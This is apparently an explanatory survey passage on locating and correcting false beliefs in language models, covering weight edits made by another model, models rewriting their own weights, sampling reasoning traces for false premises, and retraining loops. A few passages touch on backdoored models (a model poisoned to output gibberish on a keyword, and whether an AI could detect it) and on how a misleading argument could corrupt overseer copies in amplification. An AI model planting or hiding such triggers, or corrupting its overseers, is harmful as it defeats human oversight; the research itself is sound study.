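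Astra's edit does somewhat more when the model can use up to 32,768 tokens, scoring higher than both the gradient edits and the model with thinking off. The model uses about 22,000 tokens per answer at that limit, so it may be reasoning for longer from what it already knows. When Syed added the larger gradient edit at half strength to Astra's, the score rose to 62.2 percent with about half as many tokens. Syed chose that strength using the test problems, so the figure is somewhat too favourable.

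A control experiment shows that the repair doesn't require choosing weights precisely if enough of them are trained. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights barely helped (16.3 percent), but training 139,750 random weights gave 43.4 percent, nearly as much as training the best ones. An edit the size of Astra's is therefore less precise than it sounds, although Astra had to choose its values without gradients.

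Most of the 140 weights carry signals that hardly change from one token to the next. If such a signal stays near 2.2, changing its outgoing weights by Δ adds about 2.2Δ to the stream at every token. To test this explanation, Syed trained an edit confined to four of these signals, then replaced the edit with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model's activations. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5 percent, the edited model 42.7 percent and the model with the fixed vectors 45.8 percent. The edit works by adding a nearly constant vector that helps the model finish, which can succeed even if the model has no faulty mechanism to repair.

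The location of a repair is equally weak evidence of where the fault lies. Astra's edit is in layers 15 and 19, and the core of Syed's is in layers 0 to 2. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra search for a repair to the same model three more times. All three edits were in layer 23 and raised the MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. The most effective one changed only 1,023 weights, while the other two changed more than a million each. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that an edit to a fact can succeed in a layer whether or not tracing identifies that layer.

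For this fault, retraining on the model's own correct answers was quicker than diagnosis and gave similar results. It did not require knowing why the model looped. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proposes another alternative, an optimiser that uses only forward passes.

### Errors without a common cause

Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely looped. Its mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, and Astra could not find an edit that significantly improved its mathematics. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* attributes this to the errors having no single local cause that a targeted edit could remove.

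This negative result matters more for correcting beliefs than the large gain on Qwen does, but it has two possible explanations. Gemma may have sound arithmetic that many small, separate faults disrupt. Or the model may be too small to have learned arithmetic well enough, in which case removing faults would not help. Turning off Qwen's thinking showed that it had the ability. Without a comparable test for Gemma, one failed attempt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

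Hu and colleagues gathered broader evidence by having Astra edit two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights, for seven tests. Astra tried its edits on development questions, and the researchers then scored them on separate test questions. The table gives the score before editing and the change in percentage points. An asterisk means that Astra rejected its edit and kept the original weights.

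| Test | 0.8B before | 0.8B change | 9B before | 9B change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 8.35 | +29.45 | 97.70 | −0.35* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.40 | +36.72 | 89.30 | +1.85 |
| SciBench (scientific problems) | 1.38 | +17.11 | 72.46 | +3.03 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 25.25 | +4.42 | 80.05 | +1.01* |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17 | +0.90* | 82.89 | −0.74* |
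| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 | +0.24* | 34.57 | −1.11* |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | +1.54 |

The large gains were all in the small model, on tests where it had been doing very badly. They seem to come from removing one shared obstacle, since the edit that Astra made for mathematics raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the edit it made for SciBench. On the two tests that depend most on factual knowledge, nothing Astra tried made a worthwhile difference. Each search allowed only 50 requests to run the model, so a longer one might do better. But if a model gets different medical questions wrong for different reasons, even a longer search would not find a single setting that fixes them.

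It would help if an editor could tell in advance whether a skill is blocked, so that an edit could release it, or missing altogether. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes five tasks in which an agent must decide this. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi assume, but do not show, that edits requiring missing knowledge are infeasible. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on average, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. The agents also did badly at repairing loops. Of the four models that attempted the four loop-repair tasks, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on more than one. Some of these scores may be too low, because any run that the software flagged for a possible rule violation counts as zero until someone reviews it.

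Watching behaviour is a better way to make the distinction. Turning off Qwen's thinking immediately revealed the hidden ability and required no knowledge of its weights.

Correcting a thousand unrelated false facts would take a thousand separate edits, and side effects accumulate when one model is edited many times. A false belief in core knowledge is more like the loops in that a single error causes many wrong answers. If one mechanism supplied "fish" whenever the model reasoned about swallows, one edit could correct its answers about gills, scales and nests. None of these experiments involved repairing a belief of that kind.

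### Finding a fault from the weights alone

Takehi and colleagues also tested whether Astra can tell what a network does from its weights alone. They showed it four small networks trained to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, and it named all four games. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this test at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts. Both models did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, which shows that the models had been using the weights and not just guessing from the prompt.

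However, each input to the first layer of these networks corresponds to one square of a ten-by-ten board and one type of object, such as the player or an obstacle. If an object never appears on a square, training leaves the weights for that input small. Plotting the size of the weights therefore produces a rough picture of the board, in which a person can spot Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

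Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to test whether Astra could identify more than the visual layout. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player actually whacks a mole by choosing the "no-op" action. In a game about a falling asteroid, Astra described the layout correctly but missed that the spaceship below was firing the hazards. To find a false belief, an engineer needs to know what a network does with its inputs, and Astra mostly missed this.

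Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a related weakness in Claude Opus 5.5. One network sorted photographs from the well-known CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. From the network's weights, Claude correctly worked out that the outputs formed a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals). When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the groups in their new positions, but it named the classes in the dataset's usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photographs, and interpreted an output as "frog" because of a feature that responds most strongly to trees.

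This is a serious problem for finding false beliefs this way, because a false belief is a place where a model departs from what a well-informed reader expects. If the reader fills gaps with its own knowledge, it may look at the weights for "swallow" and report "bird" when the model has stored "fish". Ahmed's results come from one reader, small image networks and mostly single runs, so they show that this kind of error can happen but not how common it is.

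Reading a language model's weights alone has shown, at most, which model is suspicious. Ahmed reports that in the MIT experiments, Astra could not tell from the weights which of two models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user), but could when it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two language models with 190 million weights, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish in response to a keyword. Astra could open the files but not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoning had lasted throughout training. When the researchers had poisoned the model afterwards, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour.

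Critics of the MIT post have focused on this difference between reading weights and experimenting with a model. Goworek and colleagues cite Matthew Honnibal's objection that every experiment on a language model involved Python, and the repair of Qwen also involved running it. They did not rerun that repair. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, sees Astra's work as competent interpretability research of a familiar kind. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told the Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. If so, Astra may save researchers a lot of work without being able to read anything they could not.

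### Models that edit their own weights

The editor can be the model itself rather than a stronger one. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave versions of Qwen3.5 access to their own weights, with up to 20 forward passes per session and no gradients. Before each session, the software tested the model on practice problems and reported how often it was right, ran out of tokens or repeated itself. The model could then examine its activations, weaken a matrix's output along a chosen direction, and compare its answers with and without the edit.

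The best edit by the version with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent on 490 new mathematics problems. The fault was again repetition. On one problem, the unedited model repeated one sentence 549 times and never answered. A report on the model's behaviour had already identified the repetition, so the model did not discover it by reading its weights.

Fan and colleagues write that the model in use only got better over eight sessions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The model withdrew five edits and submitted three, one of which brought no significant gain. Smaller versions did worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model withdrew edits that had reduced its accuracy to zero, and the 9-billion-weight model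 submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

In another test, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by replacing eight rows of one matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as the normal entries. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix and wrote new values, which raised the copy's accuracy on mathematics from 0 to 33 percent. On image tasks not used in the repair, the copy recovered 83 percent of the original accuracy. This test comes closer to finding a fault in the weights themselves, but numbers that large would stand out in a simple table of averages, whereas the weights that encode a false belief such as "swallows are fish" need not look any different from those that encode "trout are fish".

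### Whether an edit can add knowledge

None of these repairs shows that an editor gave a language model new knowledge, but two other studies come closer. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) builds on the fact that a model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. In most runs, the editing model measured how those examples shifted the activations at the end of the prompt and wrote the same shift into the weights. The edited model could then do the task without seeing the examples. It was as accurate as a model fine-tuned on them, but did worse when the wording changed. When the editors could not add examples of their own, only the strongest editor still matched fine-tuning.

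Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, have a language model write a program that calculates new weights for a network from its current weights and a description of a task. They report that such programs install new abilities from rules, demonstrations and labelled examples. Running the same program on a separately trained network also worked, but copying the weight changes from the first network did not. This suggests that the useful weights are in different places in each network, so an engineer cannot correct a belief in one model and copy the correction into another.

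In both studies, the new information came from outside the network, as examples or rules. An editor can also draw on its own knowledge, though results so far are modest. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its networks were right about half the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of every digit gave 82 percent accuracy, and training the same kind of network gave 97 percent. Astra did much better at games such as Breakout, where a few explicit rules are enough to play well.

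"Swallows are birds" is easier to state than the shape of a handwritten 9, but its consequences for gills, lungs and nests involve much of what a model knows about animals. To add those consequences to the weights with either of these methods, an engineer would first have to supply rules or examples that cover them, and could then fine-tune the model on the same rules or examples.

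## Sampling reasoning to find a model's false premises

The fault that Astra repaired in Qwen was easy to see because the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. A false premise is harder to notice. If a model recommends an underwater nest box for swallows, the answer is plainly wrong, but the premise that swallows are fish may appear only in the reasoning the model writes before answering. An engineer can collect that reasoning for many questions and look for recurring false statements.

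To find a model's false premises, an engineer chooses questions, samples many reasoning traces for each, splits the traces into separate claims, merges claims that mean the same thing into a list of apparent beliefs, and checks each belief against evidence. The beliefs are only apparent because a claim in a trace may be a guess or a slip, or may have played no part in producing the answer.

Splitting a trace into sentences can miss some of its premises, because models leave assumptions unstated. A trace might go straight from "swallows move as if swimming" to "so they have gills". *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write each step in three parts: the context it draws on, an explanation that states background assumptions (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. The model would then have to write "swallows are fish" in the explanation. But the format also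 changes the task, and a model asked for an assumption may supply one it would not otherwise have used.

Merging determines how often a premise seems to recur. "Swallows are fish" and "the swallow, like other fish" should count as one belief. If the software merges too little, a common premise looks like several rare ones, and if it merges too much, it may treat "swallows live near water" and "swallows live in water" as the same belief.

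### Asking for reasons and looking for contradictions

This approach is older than today's reasoning models. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues recorded Macaw's yes-or-no answers to statements about 85 animals and plants, along with the model's confidence in each. They also supplied general rules, such as that anything that is a dog has a tail and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. A solver then decided which answers to reverse, by making this total as small as possible:

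cost = confidence of each answer reversed + weight of each rule broken

Suppose the model assigns confidence 0.9 to "a swallow is a bird" and 0.6 to "a swallow is a fish", and the rule against being both has a weight of 1. The penalty is 1 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for rejecting "bird", and 0.6 for rejecting "fish". The solver picks the smallest penalty, so it rejects "fish".

This raised Macaw's F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses, by 17 points from about 69. The solver also made mistakes. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver reversed this answer because several weak rules, such as those about having a tail and catching mice, outweighed one strong rule.

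Macaw accepted about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it accepted were true. One statement it accepted was that a poodle is a bathroom. Its other answers probably didn't depend on that claim, so a "yes" to an odd question may show only that the model tends to say yes. A false premise that the model states without being asked about it is better evidence of a belief.

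BeliefBank could not find such premises, because its researchers had written the statements and rules themselves. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the model supply them instead. Their system, REFLEX, turns each possible answer into a statement and asks the model for premises that would make it true. It then asks the model separately whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion. It repeats this for each premise, down to a fixed depth, and adds the negation of every statement. A solver then looks for contradictions in the resulting network, which averages more than 350 statements per question.

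In one example, the model supports "spiders give live birth" with the premises that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. Sampling the model's reasoning reveals the false belief that spiders are rodents without anyone having to think of asking about it.

On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the beliefs obey, from 86–88 percent to about 96 percent. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong but not which one, and the solver keeps the beliefs that the model holds most firmly. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and found that about 30 percent involved false beliefs it had failed to correct. In one case, the model was sure that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver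 reversed the model's correct belief that river deltas cannot always provide fresh water.

Searching for contradictions in a model's answers is least useful for finding the false beliefs that matter most, because the more answers a false belief affects, the fewer contradictions there are to find. If a model believes that swallows are fish and answers questions about their gills, scales and nests accordingly, its answers agree with one another. An engineer then needs evidence from outside the model to find the error.

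### Working backwards from a wrong answer

When outside evidence shows that an answer is wrong, the engineer can look for the premise that would explain it. Niwa and colleagues do this by having the model fill in a blank between the question and its own wrong answer:

[question] The concise fact to solve the problem is that ____. Therefore, the answer is [answer].

A model that filled the blank in the usual way, from left to right, would ignore the answer that follows it. Niwa and colleagues' forward-backward beam search takes both sides into account. For a question x, an answer y and a candidate statement b, it looks for the b that maximises

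P(b | x) × P(y | x, b)

The first factor, the forward probability, measures how likely the statement is to follow the question. The second, the backward probability, measures how likely the given answer is once the statement is added.

The search builds the statement one token at a time. At each point it takes the eight most probable next tokens, lets the model complete the statement after each one, and measures how probable the given answer then becomes. It ranks the candidates by

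score = λ log P(forward) + (1 − λ) log P(backward)

and keeps the best four. The weight λ depends on the number of tokens written, t, and the expected length of the statement, T:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(α(2t/T − 1)))

λ gives more weight to tokens that fit the question early in the statement, and to tokens that lead to the answer later on. Niwa and colleagues set α to 0.3, which moves λ only from about 0.57 to 0.43, so the two criteria count almost equally throughout.

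Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to "Do swallows have gills?", and the statement so far is "swallows are". The model gives "birds" a forward probability of 0.6 and "fish" 0.1. But the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after "fish" and 0.02 after "birds". With λ at 0.5, "fish" scores −1.2 and "birds" −2.2, so the search chooses "fish".

These invented numbers also show a weakness of the search. It finds the statement that best links the question to the answer, even if the model doesn't believe that statement. Here the model gives "birds" six times the probability of "fish", but the search writes "fish" because the wrong answer requires it. In a real example, a model answered that the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, has the best camouflage in the Sahara. The search produced the premise that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the Sahara's sand. The model may have already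 believed this, or it may have invented it to justify the answer. Niwa and colleagues did not have people judge whether the statements were plausible. Their main evidence, which is indirect, is that retraining against these statements improved accuracy. An engineer could add REFLEX's check, which asks the model in a separate conversation whether the premise is true.

This search requires the model's probabilities. Someone who receives only text can still approximate the backward probability by putting a candidate premise in the prompt and counting how often the wrong answer follows. The full search is also slow. With eight candidates at each token, a 20-token statement requires at least 160 trial completions.

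### Finding the step where an error enters

A long reasoning trace may contain dozens of claims before its wrong answer. To find the error, an engineer can cut the trace after each sentence, have the model continue from there many times, and record how often it reaches the right answer. If the share of correct answers falls from 70 percent to 5 percent after one sentence, that sentence probably introduced the error.

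Doing this thoroughly is expensive. A public data set that Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, uses has 100 continuations for every sentence of ten wrong solutions to mathematics problems, written by a model with 14 billion weights. Merck assumes that each solution has one turning point, sentence τ:

P(correct) = p₁ before sentence τ, and p₂ from sentence τ onwards

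The software starts with a prior that p₁ is moderate and p₂ is around 5 percent. After each continuation, it updates its estimate of τ and next samples from the point likely to reduce the uncertainty most. About 100 continuations per solution were usually enough to find a reasonable turning point. Merck estimates that this method reduces the sampling needed by roughly a hundredfold when the trace contains a clear error.

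In one solution, the turning point was the claim that 4 does not appear among the units digits 1 to 8. When the model continued from just before that sentence, it made this claim only about a quarter of the time, which suggests a slip rather than a belief. Other solutions were less clear. In one, the model switched between two readings of the question, and no single sentence was responsible. In another, many continuations from the marked sentence never reached an answer, so part of the drop came from endless recursion. Merck describes the method as work in progress, and ten solutions from one model are too few to show how reliable it is.

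More basically, the method can miss false beliefs that a model holds firmly, because it looks for a drop in the share of correct answers. If a model is convinced that swallows are fish, its share of correct answers on a problem that depends on this is close to zero from the first sentence, so there is no drop to find. The data set excludes such problems, since it contains only those that the model solves between 25 and 75 percent of the time. To find such a belief, the engineer would have to replace a suspected premise with a true one, such as "swallows are birds", and see whether the share of correct answers rises.

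### How well models find their own errors

An alternative to resampling is to ask the model to reread its trace and point to the first mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion weights. They told each model that its answer was wrong and asked where the first error was. They then cut the trace just before the place the model named and checked whether the remaining text was free of errors.

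The remaining text was clean in 60 to 80 percent of cases when the models had written their reasoning in separate steps, but in only 30 to 45 percent when they had written continuous text. In continuous text, they tended to point to a passage after the original mistake, so the mistake stayed in. A model that continued from a clean beginning was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer.

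A model could pass this test by always naming the first step, but the larger models' choices clustered around the step labeled correct, so they were not simply choosing early steps. That label is uncertain because it came from three stronger models, which all chose the same step in only 51 percent of cases. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step that any of them named.

The models did worse when nobody told them the answer was wrong. A single self-check flagged 68 percent of wrong answers, but also a third of the right ones. Requiring nine checks to agree reduced false alarms to about 5 percent, but the checks caught only 35 percent of wrong answers.

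Ling, Liu and colleagues (*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, 2026) asked four smaller commercial models to check solutions taken from a test set rather than solutions the models had written. The models identified the first error in 58 to 66 percent of cases. Telling them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The strongest current models might do better, but the result suggests that a model can have the correct answer and still have trouble finding why a solution is wrong.

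Neither study separates slips from settled false beliefs. Self-checking should work much better for slips, because a model that miscounted digits may correct the error when it counts again, while one that believes swallows are fish can reread that sentence many times without finding anything wrong.

Comparing traces has the same limitation. Ling and colleagues improve a model's reasoning by sampling five traces, discarding steps that few of them share, and building a new trace from the rest. They observe that flawed steps tend to differ between traces while correct ones recur. But a false belief also recurs, so this procedure would keep it. Recurrence is still useful for diagnosis, because a false claim that appears in one trace out of a hundred is probably a slip, while one that appears in forty is probably a belief.

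### How many samples are enough

A premise has to appear in the samples before anyone can check it. If the model writes it in a share p of its traces, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n traces is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a premise appears in 2 percent of traces, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Seeing it once is not enough to distinguish it from a slip, so the table also gives the chance of seeing it at least twice. The last figure in the table is the number of samples needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

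| Share of traces with the premise | Seen at least once in 100 | Seen at least twice in 100 | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 60% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 9% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, a premise that is absent from 100 sampled traces could still appear in almost 3 percent of the traces the model produces.

The share p depends on the questions. Suppose that "swallows are fish" appears in 20 percent of traces about nests and in no others, and that one question in ten is about nests. The average is again 2 percent. If the engineer samples one trace for each of 100 different questions drawn at random, the chance of seeing the premise is still 87 percent. If the engineer draws one question and samples it 100 times, the chance falls to about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten the question is not about nests. It is usually better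 to spread samples over many questions first, then sample repeatedly where something suspicious appears.

If no question brings out the premise, p is zero and further sampling doesn't help. This is a larger gap than rare premises, which an engineer is less likely to miss after drawing more samples. People tend to ask about errors they can already imagine, so they may never think of the question that would reveal the premise. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) points out that a standard set of test questions has the same problem, since it cannot reveal knowledge outside its own scope.

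### Listing a model's knowledge by recursive querying

One approach is to let the model's answers determine the next questions. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) first prompted GPT-4o-mini for all the facts it could give about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model returned triples, which are statements in the form subject, relation, object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The model then picked out the named things among the objects, and the software prompted it about each one in turn.

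After ten rounds, this process had produced GPTKB, a collection of 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. The process took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. Some of GPTKB's relations, such as people's hobbies, have no counterpart in Wikidata, so a test built from Wikidata would not have covered them.

To estimate how much of GPTKB was true, they searched the web for 1,000 of its triples and had another model judge whether the results supported each one. Of these, 31 percent were true, 61 percent plausible, 1 percent implausible and 7 percent false. If the sample is representative, GPTKB contains about seven million false statements. These are candidates for correction, but many may not be beliefs. The prompt encouraged the model to list more facts about well-known subjects, and a model that runs out of facts may invent some. For example, the fictional characters it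 listed include a numbered series of police officers who apparently do not exist.

Asking a model the same question many times helps to separate what it believes from what it makes up. When Hu, Nguyen and colleagues asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, the largest group of similar responses contained 52 lists of about 21 triples each. Together these lists contained 79 different triples, and the average triple appeared in 14 of the 52 lists. Some of the variation was only in wording, but a single list is still an unreliable record of what the model believes, and GPTKB was built from a single pass.

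The collection also shows how difficult merging is. The software reduced 788,000 relation names to 567,000 but left at least five separate entries for the river Elbe. Three gave its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. Only 8,000 of the 318,000 statements that one person is married to another had a matching statement with the names reversed.

Later versions address some of these problems. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 building *GPTKB v1.5*, a collection of similar size from GPT-4.1, a stronger model. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) is smaller, with 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects, but it merges duplicates during the crawl and lets users inspect those decisions. Another crawl might not produce the same list. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that the original crawl was a single run, in English only, from one starting point, and that the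 researchers stopped it artificially at the tenth round.

The original crawl would probably also have missed the belief about swallows. It follows only named things, such as people, places and films, because earlier attempts that followed every word ended up collecting translations and other facts about language. "Swallow" is a common noun, so the crawl would never have queried the model about it. Classes of things appear in a separate hierarchy that the model helped to build, and a judge considered only 64 percent of its links correct. Core knowledge is often about kinds of things, so that hierarchy may be a better place to look for it than the 101 million triples.

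### Who decides that a premise is false

Every method so far depends on a checker at some point. In GPTKB, a judging model checked only whether search results supported each statement, which a judge can do even if it has less factual knowledge than the model it is checking. But the judge could classify only 38 percent of cases as true or false from those results, and most of the rest were left as plausible.

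The choice of reference also affects which subjects a checker rejects. Only 37 percent of GPTKB's subjects appear in Wikidata, but web searches confirmed that 74 percent exist, so a checker who rejected every subject missing from Wikidata would have rejected many real ones.

A formal proof checker avoids relying on opinion, but only for part of the problem. LogicTrack translates each step of a trace into logic and uses a solver to test whether the conclusion follows. It gives the step a score:

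score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity

Validity is 1 if the solver proves the conclusion, 0 if it refutes the conclusion or cannot parse the translation, and an intermediate value if it cannot decide. Fidelity is 1 if the premises are consistent with one another, rest on the facts given in the problem and not on the claim being tested, and add only acceptable background assumptions. If a trace argues that swallows are fish, that fish have gills, and that swallows therefore have gills, the solver finds the step valid. Another language model judges the background assumptions, so whether the step passes depends on that model. If it also classifies swallows as fish, the false premise gets the full score.

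The solver can also fail to verify sound reasoning. On one logic test, GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly, but the solver could not verify 11 percent of its steps. Some of those steps may have been wrong, and others may have been hard to translate.

Reviewers can easily recognise that a swallow is not a fish, but they have more trouble judging a claim that may come from training data they haven't read. For example, a model may generate the claim that one population of swallows winters somewhere no field guide mentions. The claim could come from a recent tracking study, or it could have no basis. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all rely on the same field guides, and comparing the claim with other models' answers doesn't help much if those models were trained on the same text.

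Reviewers can still ask the model for evidence they can check, such as the study itself, a calculation they can repeat, or a prediction they can test. They can also look for contradictions, since they don't need to know where the swallows winter to see that two incompatible answers can't both be right. Some claims will remain undecided, and an engineer should leave those out of the training data, because if the model was right and the reviewers were wrong, retraining would replace a true belief with a false one.

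## Correcting reasoning traces and retraining on them

Once reviewers have confirmed that a premise is false, an engineer can turn the traces that contain it into training data.

### The correct-and-retrain loop

Suppose someone asks a model where to put a nest box for swallows. It writes that swallows are fish, that fish live in water, and that the box should therefore go underwater. To correct the model, the engineer would take these steps:

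1. Cut the trace just before its first false step, "swallows are fish".
2. Write a true step there instead, "swallows are birds".
3. Have the model continue from that point. It might now write that many swallows nest on buildings and that the box should go under the eaves.
4. Discard the new trace if its answer or any of its steps fails a check.
5. Fine-tune the model on the traces that pass.
6. Sample the retrained model on new questions, and start again if the false premise still appears.

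The engineer has to cut the trace at the first false step because the rest depends on it. Fish do live in water, and a box for fish would belong there. If the engineer corrected only the answer, the trace would go from fish living in water to a box under the eaves, and the model would learn to draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the corrected trace:

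loss = −Σ log P(token | the question and all earlier tokens)

Retraining on the corrected trace makes "birds" more probable after "swallows are". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if "birds" rises from 0.3 to 0.9, "fish" can have a probability of at most 0.1. But this limit applies only at that point in that text. The model may still write "the swallow, like other fish" in another trace, or answer a question about gills without stating any premise. The engineer therefore needs corrected traces for many questions, in many wordings.

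Models seem to learn more from text that resembles their own, which is a reason not to have a person write the rest of each trace by hand. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-weight Gemma model on human-written solutions to mathematics problems, and it then solved 17 percent of MATH-500. When a larger Gemma model first reworded the same solutions, the score was 20 percent. For a 9-billion-weight model, rewording raised the score from 30 to 37 percent. Chandra and colleagues think the reworded solutions were closer to what the models would have written. However, rewording lowered perplexity on the solutions only from about 4.00 to 3.87, so this similarity may not explain the whole gain.

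### Amplification, STaR and deductive closure

The loop is a special case of iterated distillation and amplification, an older proposal by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the amplification step, an overseer solves a problem by delegating parts of it to several copies of a model and combining their answers. This is slower than asking one copy but should give a better result. In the distillation step, developers train a model to produce that result directly, then use the new model for the next round. In the correct-and-retrain loop, sampling and correcting traces is the amplification, and fine-tuning is the distillation.

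*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an essay on Christiano's ideas, describes how an error could spread through such a system. A misleading argument might corrupt one copy of the overseer, which could pass the argument on to others. The risk grows with the number of copies. If each of 100 copies independently had a 1 percent chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least one would be is 63 percent. Christiano proposes restricting what each copy can see, so that people can verify beforehand that no permitted input will corrupt it. He speculates that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe, a limit the essay equates to about ten words of ordinary English. A reasoning trace is much longer, so the same safeguard would not work for a model that checks whole traces. A false belief in the original model is also harder to contain than an attack, because every copy has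 it from the start.

Zelikman and colleagues (2022) built a simpler loop called STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes a trace for each question, and the software keeps the traces that reach the right answer. When the model fails, it receives the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The software then fine-tunes the model on the successful traces and repeats the process. STaR requires a set of correct answers, but nobody has to find or correct false steps in the traces.

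Checking only the final answer is a problem when the aim is to remove a false belief. A model might write that swallows are fish, that fish lay eggs, and that swallows therefore lay eggs. The answer is right, so STaR would keep the trace and train the model on the false premise. Chandra and colleagues examined ten traces with correct answers from each of two models. They judged four of one model's traces and two of the other's to be fundamentally flawed. In one trace, the model counted some combinations of courses twice but still arrived at nine, the correct number. Twenty traces are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that checking answers isn't enough to check premises.

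Deductive closure training, from 2024, starts with statements instead of traces. According to IBM Research's *Teaching AI models to improve themselves*, the model generates statements related to a seed statement, some true and some false, and estimates the probability that each is true. The software uses these estimates to find the most consistent set of true and false labels. The final step is to fine-tune the model on those labels. An engineer can supply seeds known to be true or let the model judge every statement itself.

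The choice of seeds can decide which beliefs the model learns. Suppose a model gives "swallows are fish" a probability of 0.7, "swallows have gills" 0.8 and "swallows are birds" 0.4. One simple way to compare consistent sets of labels is to multiply their probabilities. Labelling swallows as fish with gills, and not as birds, scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Labelling them as birds without gills, and not as fish, scores 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.02. Without a seed, the model would train on the first set and hold its false belief more firmly. If the engineer fixes "swallows are birds" as true, the first set is ruled out, and the model trains on the second, so it also learns that swallows have no gills.

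With trusted seeds, this method could produce some of the ripple effects that weight edits miss, without anyone having to list them. IBM Research reports that this version raised the accuracy of generated text by 26 percent in the best case. The ripple effects still depend on the model's other beliefs, which may also be false.

### Suppressing false premises

Fine-tuning on corrected traces lowers the probability of a false premise only indirectly. Niwa and colleagues lower it directly. After finding the premise that best links each question to the model's wrong answer, and another that links it to the right answer, they train the model to maximise

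loss on (false premise, wrong answer) − 0.5 × loss on (true premise, right answer)

Training normally lowers the loss on a text. This method raises the loss (gradient ascent) on the false premise and wrong answer, and lowers it on the true premise and right answer. In the swallow example, it would make "swallows are fish" followed by "yes, they have gills" less probable, and "swallows are birds" followed by "no" more probable.

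Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Reducing a premise's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 raises its loss by about 2.3, and so does reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001. The objective therefore keeps rewarding further suppression long after the model has stopped writing the premise, and engineers have to limit the training by other means to avoid damaging the model.

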